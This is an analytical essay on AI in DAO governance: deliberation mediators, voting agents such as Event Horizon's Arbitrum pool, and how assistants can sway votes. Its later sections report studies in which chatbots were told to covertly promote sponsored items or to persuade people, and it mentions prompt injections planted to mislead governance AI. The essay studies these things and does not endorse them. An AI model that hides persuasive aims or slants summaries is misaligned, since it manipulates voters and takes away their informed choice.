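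The experiments also do not show how well the method works in large groups, since no more than five people discussed a question in any group. Tessler and colleagues argue that it could in principle serve hundreds, because a newer model can read a thousand opinions at once. But each participant would still have to write an opinion, read the result and come back to comment. *Habermolt* points out that AI mediation in general speeds up the mediator's work but not the participants'. This is a serious limitation for DAOs, where most token holders do not find time even to vote.

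*The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a later work, describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That research tested reactions to the idea rather than to a system's output. Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that there is still relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

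### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics accept the experimental results but object to the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus, so a system that optimises for it may work against the free exchange he had in mind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* also criticises engineers who treat democracy as efficiently adding up beliefs people already hold. People also form their beliefs by arguing with each other, and private submissions to a machine remove much of that argument. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise calls for AI to support the human relationships involved in democratic debate.

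Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. It can record remaining disagreement, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This answers part of the criticism, but in a DAO the text usually has to end in a payload that carries out one option. Members who endorsed a fair description of their dispute have not agreed on which option that should be.

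Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that a system's training data, its target and its way of combining preferences all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. A small example shows how much the last of these can matter. Three members score two drafts out of ten:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Draft B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

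Software that uses people's scores to choose between drafts can add up the scores or try to protect the least satisfied person, and these two rules can pick different drafts. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used scores, and its developers compared rules of both kinds. Neither rule is more neutral than the other, so a DAO should choose one before anyone sees the drafts.

Adding up scores also rewards exaggeration. If Chloe gives Draft A zero and Draft B ten, Draft B wins by 22 to 18. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues lists this risk as a drawback of adding up the strength of people's preferences. Rankings prevent this because Ana and Ben both prefer Draft A and outvote Chloe however strongly she feels. With more than two drafts, though, members can still gain by submitting a false ranking.

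### Pulse and NEAR's dashboard

NEAR, a blockchain whose developers also plan AI delegates, has a tool called Pulse that tracks community sentiment and summarises discussions. Pulse helps gather views, but its summaries can leave out dissent, as other forum summaries can.

NEAR's community also has an early version of a dashboard, described in *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)*. Its discussion tool extracts the overall sentiment, main themes and core disagreements from a proposal's thread, and describes how consensus is developing. If four supporters write most of the posts, the tool could report growing consensus when other participants have only stopped replying. Showing how many people hold each position, and their voting power, would help readers judge whether the reported consensus is real.

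Another feature highlights substantive changes between versions of a proposal. This could help stakeholders reach agreement more than a sentiment score would, because a delegate who accepted the first draft can quickly see whether the second still contains what she asked for.

The dashboard also rates proposals against criteria. Authors can test their drafts before posting them, so they may revise a draft to satisfy the software before any member has commented on it. House of Stake, NEAR's governance body, has a committee that makes a first check of proposals, according to *NEAR Governance Watchfrog*. The dashboard's criteria were provisional until the committee finished its own.

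It is unclear how many members use Pulse or the dashboard, or whether either has helped opposing sides agree. The measured benefits of AI mediation described here come from the British experiments.

### Public conversation agents

In February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed several uses of AI in governance, including personal agents that vote for their users and "public conversation agents". Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* describes the latter as systems that summarise debates, identify shared positions and structure discussion without revealing private data. An agent might turn a member's private notes into a statement she is willing to share, which a system like Polis could then compare with other people's statements.

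Buterin's reason, as AMBCrypto quotes him, is that good decisions often cannot come from averaging views that people formed using only their own information. Suppose three delegates each know of a different flaw in a proposal. Each would accept one flaw but would vote no if they knew about all three. A poll would therefore show unanimous support, but all three would vote no if a system first collected what each delegate knows and shared it with the others.

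This goes further than the Habermas Machine, which combines opinions but is not designed to inform anyone. It also requires more trust, because an agent that rewrites a member's notes could omit the one flaw she knows about, and others could not notice if the notes stayed private. She would therefore need to approve the public version. Buterin also wants participants to be able to stay anonymous by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as owning a token, without revealing who she is. Such a proof does not show that two token holders are different people, so the system would still need a separate safeguard against Sybil attacks.

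### Small holders and voting blocs

Easier coordination should help small holders most, because they are numerous, scattered and rarely know each other. A bloc under one leader, like the 29 addresses that passed Proposal 289, doesn't need software to agree.

A large bloc may still need support from far fewer small holders than its opponents do. Suppose that 1,000 small holders have 100 tokens each, and a bloc with 40,000 tokens supports a proposal. If a tenth of the small holders vote, they have 10,000 tokens and lose even if they all vote no. If reminders raise their turnout to half, they have 50,000. Opponents can then win, but only if more than 450 of the 500 small holders who vote say no, while the bloc wins if 51 of them vote yes.

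Small holders therefore need agreement as well as turnout, and a tool that finds a shared position could give them both. The same tool would show the bloc the smallest concession that might win over 51 people. The bloc could then offer a small change to one group and leave the rest of the proposal as it was, without making a false statement or using a fake account.

Blocs may also have more staff and time to use such tools. Tessler and colleagues (2026) write that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate traditional consultations. AI reduces the time everyone needs, but a paid team can still submit more statements, criticise every draft and learn how the system responds. Criticism from minorities carried extra weight in the Habermas Machine's revised statements. If a governance tool did the same, a large token holder with only a few representatives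 could look like a minority and benefit from a feature that protects outnumbered people.

A DAO cannot reserve coordination tools for small holders, because a large holder can qualify by splitting its tokens among many addresses. It can give everyone the tools' results at the same time, so that no side learns first where the others might compromise. It can also show how many tokens the supporters of each position hold and ask representatives to disclose who pays them. Neither measure would reveal tokens that a bloc hides until the last minute, as the Golden Boys did.

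## Agents that vote for token holders

A voting agent votes for a token holder instead of only advising her. She states her preferences, and the software reads each proposal, chooses an option and votes unless she intervenes. This could raise turnout much more than better summaries would, because holders take part even when they do nothing, but it also turns the software's mistakes directly into votes.

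### From preferences to a recorded vote

An agent first needs a description of what its owner wants. Event Horizon, a team that runs voting agents for several DAOs, asks new users a few questions that take less than two minutes. An agent can also learn from its owner's past votes and messages. The simplest systems store this information as a short text and give it to a language model along with each proposal. A developer can instead train the model further on the owner's decisions, but small holders who rarely vote have made few decisions to learn from.

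Any description of a token holder's preferences has gaps. If she asks for lower spending and better security, the agent has to guess whether she would pay $500,000 for a security audit.

Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* explains that the team's agents, much like assistants, draw on a database of forum posts as well as the proposal. The model reads these together with the owner's description and picks an option. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of UOMI Network, where agents instead vote for token holders according to rules set in advance on the blockchain. Such rules are easier to check, but they cannot handle a proposal their author did not foresee.

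A careful agent asks its owner when it is unsure. Software can estimate the agent's uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answer changes. This detects unstable answers, but not a misunderstanding that produces the same wrong answer every time. The operator also has to decide how often to bother the owner. If an agent handles 100 proposals a year and asks about the 20 hardest, the owner gets a question every two or three weeks. If she doesn't reply, the agent has to abstain or guess.

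A token holder can give an agent permission to vote by delegating tokens to its address, which lets the agent vote with them but not sell or move them. On Snapshot, voters can change their choice until the poll closes, so an agent can vote early and leave time for a correction. The standard contracts for on-chain votes accept only one vote from each address, so an agent there should show its owner the intended vote and wait before casting it. If it waits too long and the transaction fails, the owner loses her vote.

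Finally, the agent records a reason for its vote. The model generates this reason, and it may not describe what produced the choice. For example, an agent that followed a popular forum post could cite its owner's stated preferences instead. The record is more useful if it also lists the model's version, the owner's description and the documents in the input, because someone else can then repeat the decision.

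### Buterin's personal agents

Buterin's February 2026 proposal for personal agents is meant to address the limits of human attention. DAOs ask their members to judge thousands of decisions in many fields, and few have the time or knowledge for even one field. Delegation hands these decisions to a small group. Traders Union reports that Buterin considers this disempowering because holders lose their continuing influence once they choose a delegate.

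He would instead give each person a private language model trained on her own writing. According to an account republished by MEXC, a crypto exchange, the agent would infer its owner's preferences from her writing, past conversations and direct statements, and cast all the necessary votes for her. It would consult her when it was unsure how she would vote and considered the issue important.

Buterin does not want AI to govern by itself. He earlier opposed letting an AI allocate funds, and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* quotes his warning that people would plant prompt injections wherever the AI might read them. Personal agents spread the decision across many owners instead of making one AI with control of the budget an obvious target, but the same planted text could still mislead thousands of them if they run on the same model.

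The proposal also depends on privacy. In an earlier post, Buterin argued that governance without privacy becomes a "social game", according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*. An agent that has studied years of someone's messages holds far more information about her than her votes reveal, and a company that hosts the agent may be able to read all of it. Running the agent on the owner's device avoids this, but the device has to be powerful enough to run a capable model.

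Some decisions also involve information that most members should not see, such as the evidence in a pay dispute. For these, Buterin suggests multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the others' data. Suppose two members privately score a request for compensation at 7 and 4. Software splits each score into three random parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each of three computers:

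| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member's score | 12 | −9 | 4 | 7 |
| Second member's score | −3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 9 | −4 | 6 | 11 |

Each computer adds its two numbers and publishes only the sum. The three sums add up to 11, the correct total, although no computer has either score. The same principle could let an agent examine confidential evidence and release only its vote. Running a language model this way takes a very large number of such steps, so it is much slower than running the model normally. The owner also could not check whether her agent had interpreted the evidence correctly, because she could not see it herself.

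### Delegates with a declared bias

A personal agent needs its holder's personal data. Blockful, a software company that works on DAO governance, avoided that need by building delegates with fixed, published biases, so that holders could choose one they agreed with. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes a first version for ENS. The software watches for new proposals and gives the model the proposal, the DAO's constitution and the delegate's bias. The model then votes yes or no and gives a reason.

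One delegate strongly favours funding for public goods, meaning open-source projects that anyone can use and that benefit ENS. Its instructions are to consider a project's impact and whom the project serves. A token holder can read these instructions in a minute, but it is harder to learn what motivates a human delegate, who may have undisclosed interests.

The bias gives little guidance on other subjects, though. Blockful writes that the delegate supports only proposals that advance its objective. Taken literally, this means the delegate would have to oppose a proposal to fix a security flaw if the fix funded no public good. The constitution might lead the model to support the fix anyway, but holders cannot predict that from the declared bias.

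The delegates run on Blockful's servers. Holders can read the published instructions but have to trust that the servers use them. Blockful lists verifiable models among its likely next steps.

In 2025, Lane Rettig of the NEAR Foundation described a plan in which AI models would first advise members, then vote for large groups, and eventually represent each member individually. He wanted people to keep the final say on some matters, such as the allocation of funds. Pulse and NEAR's governance dashboard belong to the first stage, since they inform members but do not vote for them. It is unclear whether NEAR has moved beyond that stage.

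### Event Horizon's pool at Arbitrum

Event Horizon's trial at Arbitrum is much better documented, although it began as an attempt to get more people to vote. In *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024), Event Horizon asked the DAO to delegate 7 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, to a public pool for one year. It argued that someone with $500 of ARB doesn't vote because her vote changes nothing. If she got a free pass and cleared a check designed to stop Sybil attacks, she could help decide how the whole pool voted.

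All 7 million ARB of the pool's voting power goes to the option that most participants choose. Each participant in effect controls 700,000 ARB if ten take part, and 7,000 if 1,000 do. Event Horizon expected low turnout to attract new voters, because each of them would have more influence. But low turnout also makes the pool easy to capture. If 15 accounts take part, any eight that vote together control the whole pool.

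The DAO approved the plan and delegated the tokens in September 2024. It also paid 200,000 ARB to Event Horizon and 125,000 ARB to a five-member oversight committee. Any three committee members could change the pool's vote to an abstention. *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool* records that members later voted on giving this role to the MSS, a group that manages shared wallets for the DAO. Event Horizon's later posts describe the MSS as holding the veto.

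The proposal said that the pool was too small to flip a typical vote and that a rogue vote was "virtually impossible". Members could not fully check how the pool worked. *Event Horizon Proposal Review* had noted that software outside the blockchain added up participants' votes and that outsiders could not inspect its code.

Few people took part. Event Horizon (2024) reported an average of 15.2 voters over five proposals in late October, up from about seven before the delegation. In December it reported about 18 voters per proposal and 610 people with passes, so only about 3% of pass holders were voting. For the first six months as a whole, the team reported an average of 10 to 15 voters. A critic on the forum said Event Horizon had projected more than 2,600. Event Horizon called this a hypothetical figure based on assumptions, but accepted that turnout was "not good".

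According to the October update, the community had directed more than $204 million of voting power. It did so before the agents existed, so the figure is not evidence that they worked. The figure is also cumulative, so the same tokens count again for every proposal. Only $56.8 million of it concerned Arbitrum.

### The switch to agents

Event Horizon first raised the idea of voting agents in December 2024 and launched them in early 2025. It had concluded that extra voting power was an incentive but did not make up for the work of reading forums, attending calls and voting twice on each proposal. With an agent, users could give their preferences in a chat, preview the agent's vote, read the reasons for it and tell the agent to vote differently.

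Within weeks, there were more than 150 participants. By the team's count, this raised the number of Arbitrum voters with at least 1,000 ARB behind them from about 280 to 430. That count treats every agent as a voter, but an agent keeps voting after its owner has lost interest, so turnout no longer shows how many people are involved. If 150 people set up agents and 120 never return, all 150 agents still vote.

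The pool suffered a Sybil attack in a vote with about 30 participants, shortly before it moved all voting to agents. Event Horizon blamed a weak identity check and thought one of Arbitrum's delegates had done it to cause trouble. A delegate writing in *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* also complained that the pool's actions had affected his organisation in an election. He approved of Event Horizon's decision to stay out of later elections.

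The team responded by taking more control. It said it would:

- block services that hide a user's location, and look for groups of agents created from the same place
- read users' chats with their agents to find suspiciously similar instructions
- freeze suspicious groups of agents and report its reasons to the DAO, with a right for owners to appeal on the forum
- give the MSS another 22 hours after each pool vote to use its veto

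Users who wanted to vote by hand now had to tell their agent how to vote. This let Event Horizon's team, which ran the agent, read the instruction and stop the vote, though Event Horizon considered it no different from pressing a button. One user reported that every attempt to override his agent had failed. Event Horizon acknowledged that the system was more centralised, but argued that this was justified because the pool was a free public service and nobody had a right to its votes.

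The team also argued that attacks would become harder as more honest agents joined, which is true to some extent. If 90 of 150 agents support a proposal and 60 oppose it, an attacker needs 31 new agents to reverse the result, many more than in a pool of 15 with the same split. But fake agents also stay in the pool permanently, so an attacker can add them slowly and wait for a vote that matters, without returning for the votes in between.

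To reassure delegates, Event Horizon offered to make the pool abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. It said that this, together with the veto, reduced the risk to "effectively zero". The offer also removed most of the reason for joining, because the pool would vote only when its users could not change the result.

Someone would also have to decide when to apply the rule, and that decision can change the result. Suppose other voters cast 40 million votes for a proposal and 43 million against it, and the pool's users want it to pass. The proposal passes by 47 million to 43 million if the pool votes, but fails if it abstains. An operator who judges each case individually can therefore block a proposal like this one without changing the agents' votes.

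### The vote to cut the delegation

In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research organisation and Arbitrum delegate that had supported the original plan, asked the DAO to reconsider it. By then the pool was Arbitrum's 19th largest delegate. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* gave the DAO the options of leaving the 7 million ARB in place, cutting the delegation to 100,000 ARB or ending it. L2BEAT thought the agents were worth testing, but not with enough votes to decide the DAO's business. It said 100,000 ARB would still make the pool a delegate of meaningful size.

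The main objection was that members had lent the tokens to get more people involved, and Event Horizon had switched to agents without asking them again. Some critics also rejected the idea that an agent's vote amounts to participation. One wrote that a disinterested user giving instructions is not the same as a person with something to say. Another argued that people also make mistakes but are responsible for them. Balietti and colleagues raise the same problem in their academic work, noting that nobody can attribute an AI system's decision to an accountable person.

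Event Horizon answered that every agent should represent a real person or organisation, and that it does not matter who casts the vote as long as it expresses their wishes. This is reasonable if the agent represents them accurately and they can correct it, but it does not help if nobody can tell whether they exist. SEEDGov, a delegate, asked in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* who controlled the 187 active agents, given that only 18 people had voted in December.

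The governance committee of GMX, a trading protocol, was more positive. It tried the agents and found them responsive and helpful. Entropy, another organisation active in the DAO, pointed to low participation and weak protection against Sybil attacks but still favoured further trials in which the agents had little voting power.

Several delegates were more worried about the quorum than about the agents. Arbitrum had trouble getting enough voting power to take part, and members were about to vote on lowering the requirement for its most important decisions from 5% to 4.5%. One delegate estimated that removing 7 million reliable votes would undo about a quarter of the benefit of that change. Entropy abstained because it wanted the cut to wait a week. Others wanted a middle option, such as 500,000 or 1 million ARB, which the ballot did not include.

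Event Horizon supported L2BEAT's proposal and described it as a transitional step. The pool's participants also backed the cut to 100,000 ARB, with 189 votes in favor, 25 for keeping the full delegation, three for ending it and one abstention. Under the pool's rule, all 7 million of its votes then went to the cut, which would remove most of them. The agents read the forum, where the team that built them had endorsed the proposal, so it is unclear whether they backed the cut because their owners wanted it or because they followed the discussion.

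The cut to 100,000 ARB received the most votes across the whole DAO, and turnout was more than 3% of the votable supply. The MSS then started returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*.

The decision limited one operator's voting power, not that of agents in general. *Toward Web 4.0* recommends a cap on the share of votes AI agents may hold, and reports that no DAO enforces one. x23.ai, which was building AI delegates for Optimism, had suggested on the Arbitrum forum that Arbitrum's DAO give several competing providers some voting power and compare their performance. Event Horizon replied that it did not object to such a programme but did not want to run it.

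### Whether many agents beat a few people

Event Horizon's main argument for the agents was that 1,000 of them, each voting the way its owner would in 95% of cases, would represent users better than ten people voting for themselves. It later made the same argument with 10,000 agents and 90% accuracy.

Ten voters are a poor sample. Suppose 1,000 token holders would support a proposal by 520 to 480 if all of them voted. If only ten of them, picked at random, vote, "yes" gets a majority about 43% of the time. They tie about a quarter of the time, and "no" wins the rest.

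If every owner has an agent, and each agent independently has a 10% chance of voting the wrong way, then on average the agents cast 52 supporters' votes as "no" and 48 opponents' votes as "yes". These errors almost cancel out, so the expected result is 516 to 484. The number of "yes" votes has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5, so "yes" fails to get a majority only about 5% of the time. With 95% accuracy, it fails less than 1% of the time. On these assumptions, Event Horizon is right by a wide margin.

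The errors cancel only because they go in both directions. If the agents misread a tenth of the supporters but none of the opponents, the result is different:

| | Yes | No | Agents that vote correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 520 | 480 | 100% |
| 10% of each side misread (average) | 516 | 484 | 90% |
| 10% of supporters misread | 468 | 532 | 94.8% |

The agents in the last row are more accurate than those in the row above, yet they reverse the result. Even fewer errors would do so, since misreading 21 supporters turns 520 to 480 into 499 to 501, with 97.9% of the agents voting correctly. Average accuracy is therefore of little use in judging a close vote without separate error rates for supporters and opponents.

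Real agents may well err more in one direction than the other. The model that Lee and Souther tested on shareholder proposals matched ISS's recommendations far more often when ISS supported a proposal than when it opposed one. A voting agent with a similar tendency to approve would misread token holders who oppose a proposal much more often than those who support it. Agents in the same pool also share a model, general instructions and a database of forum posts, so one misleading paragraph can affect many of them at once. If each agent is 90% accurate but they all misread the same proposals, the pool is also wrong on 10% of proposals, whether it contains ten agents or 10,000.

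Event Horizon called the lack of differences between agents one of the technology's greatest limitations. It found that changing the agents' written instructions produced only subtle differences in their reasoning, and that larger differences required further training of the models.

Event Horizon reports that at Scroll, another network that runs on top of Ethereum, 160 of 161 votes in its pool supported a software upgrade and 127 of 130 supported a new constitution. Before the pool used agents, participants who took a side were also almost unanimous on a research proposal, with 55 of 59 supporting it and three abstaining. All three proposals were probably uncontroversial, so we can't tell from these votes whether agents preserve disagreement. The pool's vote on its own delegation at Arbitrum was more divided, with about 13% of participants choosing something other than the winning option.

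Event Horizon did not publish a measured accuracy rate to support either the 90% or the 95% figure. It proposed asking users afterwards whether they agreed with their agents' votes, which would be useful. It also wanted to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction, but that would count owners who have forgotten their agents as satisfied. Owners who never vote by hand leave no votes to compare with their agents' votes.

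The pool's rule magnified the effect of errors. With 7 million ARB and a true split of 520 to 480 in favor, all 7 million votes should go to "yes". If the agents misread a tenth of the supporters as opponents, all 7 million go to "no", and the gap between the two sides in the DAO's vote moves by 14 million. If the pool split its votes in proportion to its agents' choices, "yes" would lead by 280,000 without the errors and "no" would lead by 448,000 with them, a shift of only 728,000. Event Horizon planned to add proportional voting with tools from ScopeLift, a blockchain software company, but this required an upgrade to Arbitrum's governance contract.

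## How assistance can change a result without casting a vote

An AI assistant has no votes, so it can change a result only by changing what voters see, believe or do. It steers a vote when its selection, framing, advice or timing changes the result, whether or not anyone intends it. An assistant can steer even with true statements, by choosing which ones to put first.

### Where an assistant can affect a vote

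Software can influence a vote before it begins by filtering which proposals people see. NEAR's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* describes a planned dashboard that filters proposals for quality, with AI delegates voting on those that pass. A proposal that was wrongly rejected would never reach the delegates, and the error would not appear in the voting record.

Summaries can mislead by leaving out a single word. In *X23.ai*, on Arbitrum's forum, x23.ai founder daveytea presented a feature that traces a proposal's history, using the example of a programme that had "ultimately closed down". A delegate replied that someone had proposed closing it only five days earlier and that members had not yet voted. Daveytea answered that the AI's article made this clear, and that he had only glanced at the headline about "winding down". Many voters will also read only the headline, and a member who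 thinks a programme has already closed has no reason to vote to keep it.

On Snapshot, the proposer usually sets the order of the options, although the platform's "basic" format always puts approval first. When an assistant drafts a ballot or lists the options in a chat, it sets the order instead.

A recommendation depends on whose interests the operator tells the model to serve. At KlimaDAO, the same system advised long-term holders to choose one option and short-term traders the other. If an operator made one of those profiles the default, every member who didn't change the setting would get that profile's advice.

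A simulation's assumptions matter in the same way. The Aave service providers' estimate of bad debt was almost 600 times as high for a 50% fall in ether as for a 20% fall. An assistant could quote either figure accurately, but its choice would give voters opposite impressions.

Whoever words a compromise decides which middle positions members can vote for. Arbitrum's human-written ballot on Event Horizon's delegation, for example, left out the middle amounts that some delegates wanted. An assistant that turned a forum debate into three options could exclude the same positions, and members would probably read its list as a neutral summary.

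Reminders can change who votes. At Aave, the Aave Chan Initiative (ACI), an eight-person delegate group, managed relations with other delegates and built dashboards and monitoring tools. When it decided to leave, ACI advised independent delegates to set up their own communication channels. ACI was also a party to disputes that those delegates voted on. There is no sign that it reminded only its allies, but an operator in its position easily could, and the delegates who got no reminder would not know that others had.

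### Intent, sponsorship, training and accident

An assistant's summary may leave out the main objection to a proposal because the operator told the model to favour the proposer. In Hall's trial on shareholder proposals, small changes in the instructions shifted the advice. Anyone who can read the instructions may be able to find this kind of steering.

The operator may instead have a sponsor it would rather not offend. Many DAO tools depend on grants from the DAOs they serve. proposals.app, which combines Arbitrum's forum comments and votes on one site, used a grant to build its tools for the DAO. Such a tool also has to present proposals about the grants budget. Nothing suggests that proposals.app slants them, but a sponsor can influence an operator without giving orders, because the operator knows who will decide on its next grant.

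A third possibility is that training gave the model a leaning nobody chose. Lee and Souther's comparison of Llama and Qwen3 showed that an operator who switches models to save money can change the advice a great deal without changing the instructions. Reading the instructions would not reveal the leaning, because it shows only across many answers.

The omission may also be an accident. When the founder of x23.ai asked ENS members for comments in *[Feedback Request] x23.ai*, one of them, nick.eth, noticed that the summary described work on DNSSEC, a security system for internet names, as if it had happened that week. The work was older, but someone had just replied to its thread. The mistake was small, and the founder promised to fix it, but anyone who noticed it could have deliberately put an old project back in front of voters by posting a reply.

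### The author's advantage on Snapshot

The best evidence on agenda power in DAOs is about human proposers. Balietti and colleagues examined 127,281 Snapshot proposals and about 51 million votes from October 2020 to November 2023. For each ballot option, they recorded its share of the voting power, its position in the list, whether it expressed approval, and whether the proposal's author had voted for it.

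These features often occur together. Options that express approval nearly always come first in the list, and authors chose the first option 73% of the time, so a simple average cannot separate the three. Balietti and colleagues used a regression that compares options while holding the other features constant, along with the number of options, the voting system and lasting differences between DAOs. In the main sample, which covers ballots where voters pick one option, they found these differences in the share of voting power:

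| Feature of the option | Associated advantage |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It expresses approval | 27.1 percentage points |
| It comes first instead of second | 7.7 percentage points |

The author's advantage comes partly from proposals with very few voters. Almost a quarter of the options in the main sample came from proposals with fewer than two votes. If the author is the only voter, her option gets 100% even though she has influenced no one. When the researchers excluded these proposals, the advantage fell to 39.7 points. In the largest financial protocols it was 27 to 33 points.

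Authors also vote with their own tokens. Balietti and colleagues measured the effect of this on proposals where both the author and someone else had voted. The author's option had an advantage of 45.6 points with the author's own votes included and 29.7 without them, so those votes account for about a third of the advantage and other voters for the rest. Among other voters, the advantage was 42.4 points when the author's option was first in the list and 17.6 when it was lower down, which suggests that order matters mainly when it draws attention to an option the author already supports.

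None of this proves that proposal authors change other people's votes. They may simply pick the options that most members already prefer. They usually aren't copying the running tally, because on proposals with at least ten voters the author cast the first vote 54.2% of the time, but they may know from the forum what members want. Weak proposals also tend to disappear before they reach Snapshot, so approval would do well among the rest even if the ballot had no influence. After Balietti and colleagues accounted for whether the author had voted, the advantage of approval fell from 27.1 to 7.7 points. Measuring the effect would take an experiment, such as showing the options in a random order or hiding the author's vote from some members.

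Balietti and colleagues find that a proposal's author has a smaller advantage where more people take part and more money is at stake. They think this may be because voters who have not studied a proposal follow the author's lead. If so, an assistant would most easily influence the voters who now rely on the author, and it could weaken the author's influence or replace it with its own.

### How far proxy advisers move shareholders

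Paid voting advice has a longer history in company votes than in blockchain governance. Hall's *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* cites research suggesting that a recommendation from the proxy adviser ISS might swing a shareholder vote by 20 percentage points. Lee and Souther estimate a swing of nearly 20 points.

Some of this gap would also exist if ISS published nothing, because ISS tends to oppose proposals that shareholders have their own reasons to dislike. However, Balietti and colleagues cite Malenko and Shen (2016) as evidence that shareholders do respond to proxy advisers, so the effect of ISS's recommendations is probably well above zero.

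The number does not apply directly to DAOs. An investment firm can save a lot of work by following ISS, which has advised investors for decades, but a professional delegate votes on only a few protocols and knows many of the proposers. A small token holder, like the investment firm, has too much to read, but she usually doesn't vote.

### Experiments on biased advice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows what a sponsor can achieve when people shop through a chatbot. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a large catalogue. Without telling the participants, they designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five AI models.

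| How the software promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

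Random choice would have given 20%. Putting sponsored books first had little effect by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. Participants seldom noticed the bias, and only 14.6% reported any when the chatbot hid its aim. The last column shows the average share of books that participants correctly named as promoted, counting zero for anyone who saw no bias. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

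The labels reduced the chatbot's influence by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Participants could exchange the book for a dollar. When Salvi and colleagues told them which books had been sponsored and let them choose again, most stood by their choices, and the share keeping the book fell by about five points.

The study shows that hidden instructions can work without most users noticing, but its percentages are not estimates of how many votes would change. A shopper choosing among unfamiliar books may not care much which one she gets, and nobody else in the conversation argues for a different book. A token holder may have money at stake and can read opponents' arguments on the forum, although on a routine proposal she knows nothing about, her position is closer to the shopper's.

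### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether AI can change political views more effectively than skilled people can. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

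The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win cash prizes. They moved participants' ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI models moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

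In the fourth experiment, participants received £1 and could give some of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, so the effect extended to a real decision about money, though a very small one.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

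The effects had largely faded when the researchers surveyed many of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no lasting effect on donations. This fading gives DAOs little protection, because a member can vote minutes after talking to an assistant.

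Other features of the experiments limit what they can tell us about token holders:

- The AI had instructions to persuade. A DAO assistant normally has instructions to inform, and steers only if someone changes them or something goes wrong.
- Participants heard one side. DAO members can compare the assistant's answer with posts from delegates they have known for years.
- The human persuaders had to type during the conversation and could not paste prepared text. A delegate on a forum has days to write, so AI's advantage in speed matters less there.
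- Participants were paid to talk for a quarter of an hour. Most token holders would not spend that long on a proposal.
- A change on a 100-point scale is not a change of vote. Someone who moves from 70 to 57 still supports the policy.

AI's advantage over people was also slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Expertise alone may therefore not protect delegates, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test people who vote on the same subject every week, as professional delegates do.

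No comparable evidence comes from a DAO. The tests of DAO-AI and the assistants at KlimaDAO and PowerDAO compared the software's output with past votes, without trying to influence anyone. The incidents at Compound, Aave and Arbitrum involved large holders, faulty settings and fake accounts, and none is a documented case of an AI assistant covertly steering members. Such a case may exist but would be hard to recognise, because the blockchain records how people voted but not what they read beforehand.

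### How many votes have to switch

Without measurements from DAOs, we can still calculate how large an effect would have to be to change a result. Suppose a proposal would pass by 53% to 47%. Voters with 40% of the voting power cast rely on the same assistant, which shifts a net 10% of their voting power from the winning side to the losing side. That is 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of all votes, so the proposal fails by 49% to 51%.

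Each vote that switches counts twice, because one side loses it and the other gains it. With two options, the result therefore reverses when

reliance × net switching > margin ÷ 2

In the example, the margin is six percentage points, so a net shift of more than three points reverses the result. The shift has to be net because an assistant may move people in both directions. If 10% of the reliant voting power moves to the losing side and 4% moves the other way, the net shift is 6% of that voting power, or 2.4% of all votes, and the proposal still passes by 50.6% to 49.4%.

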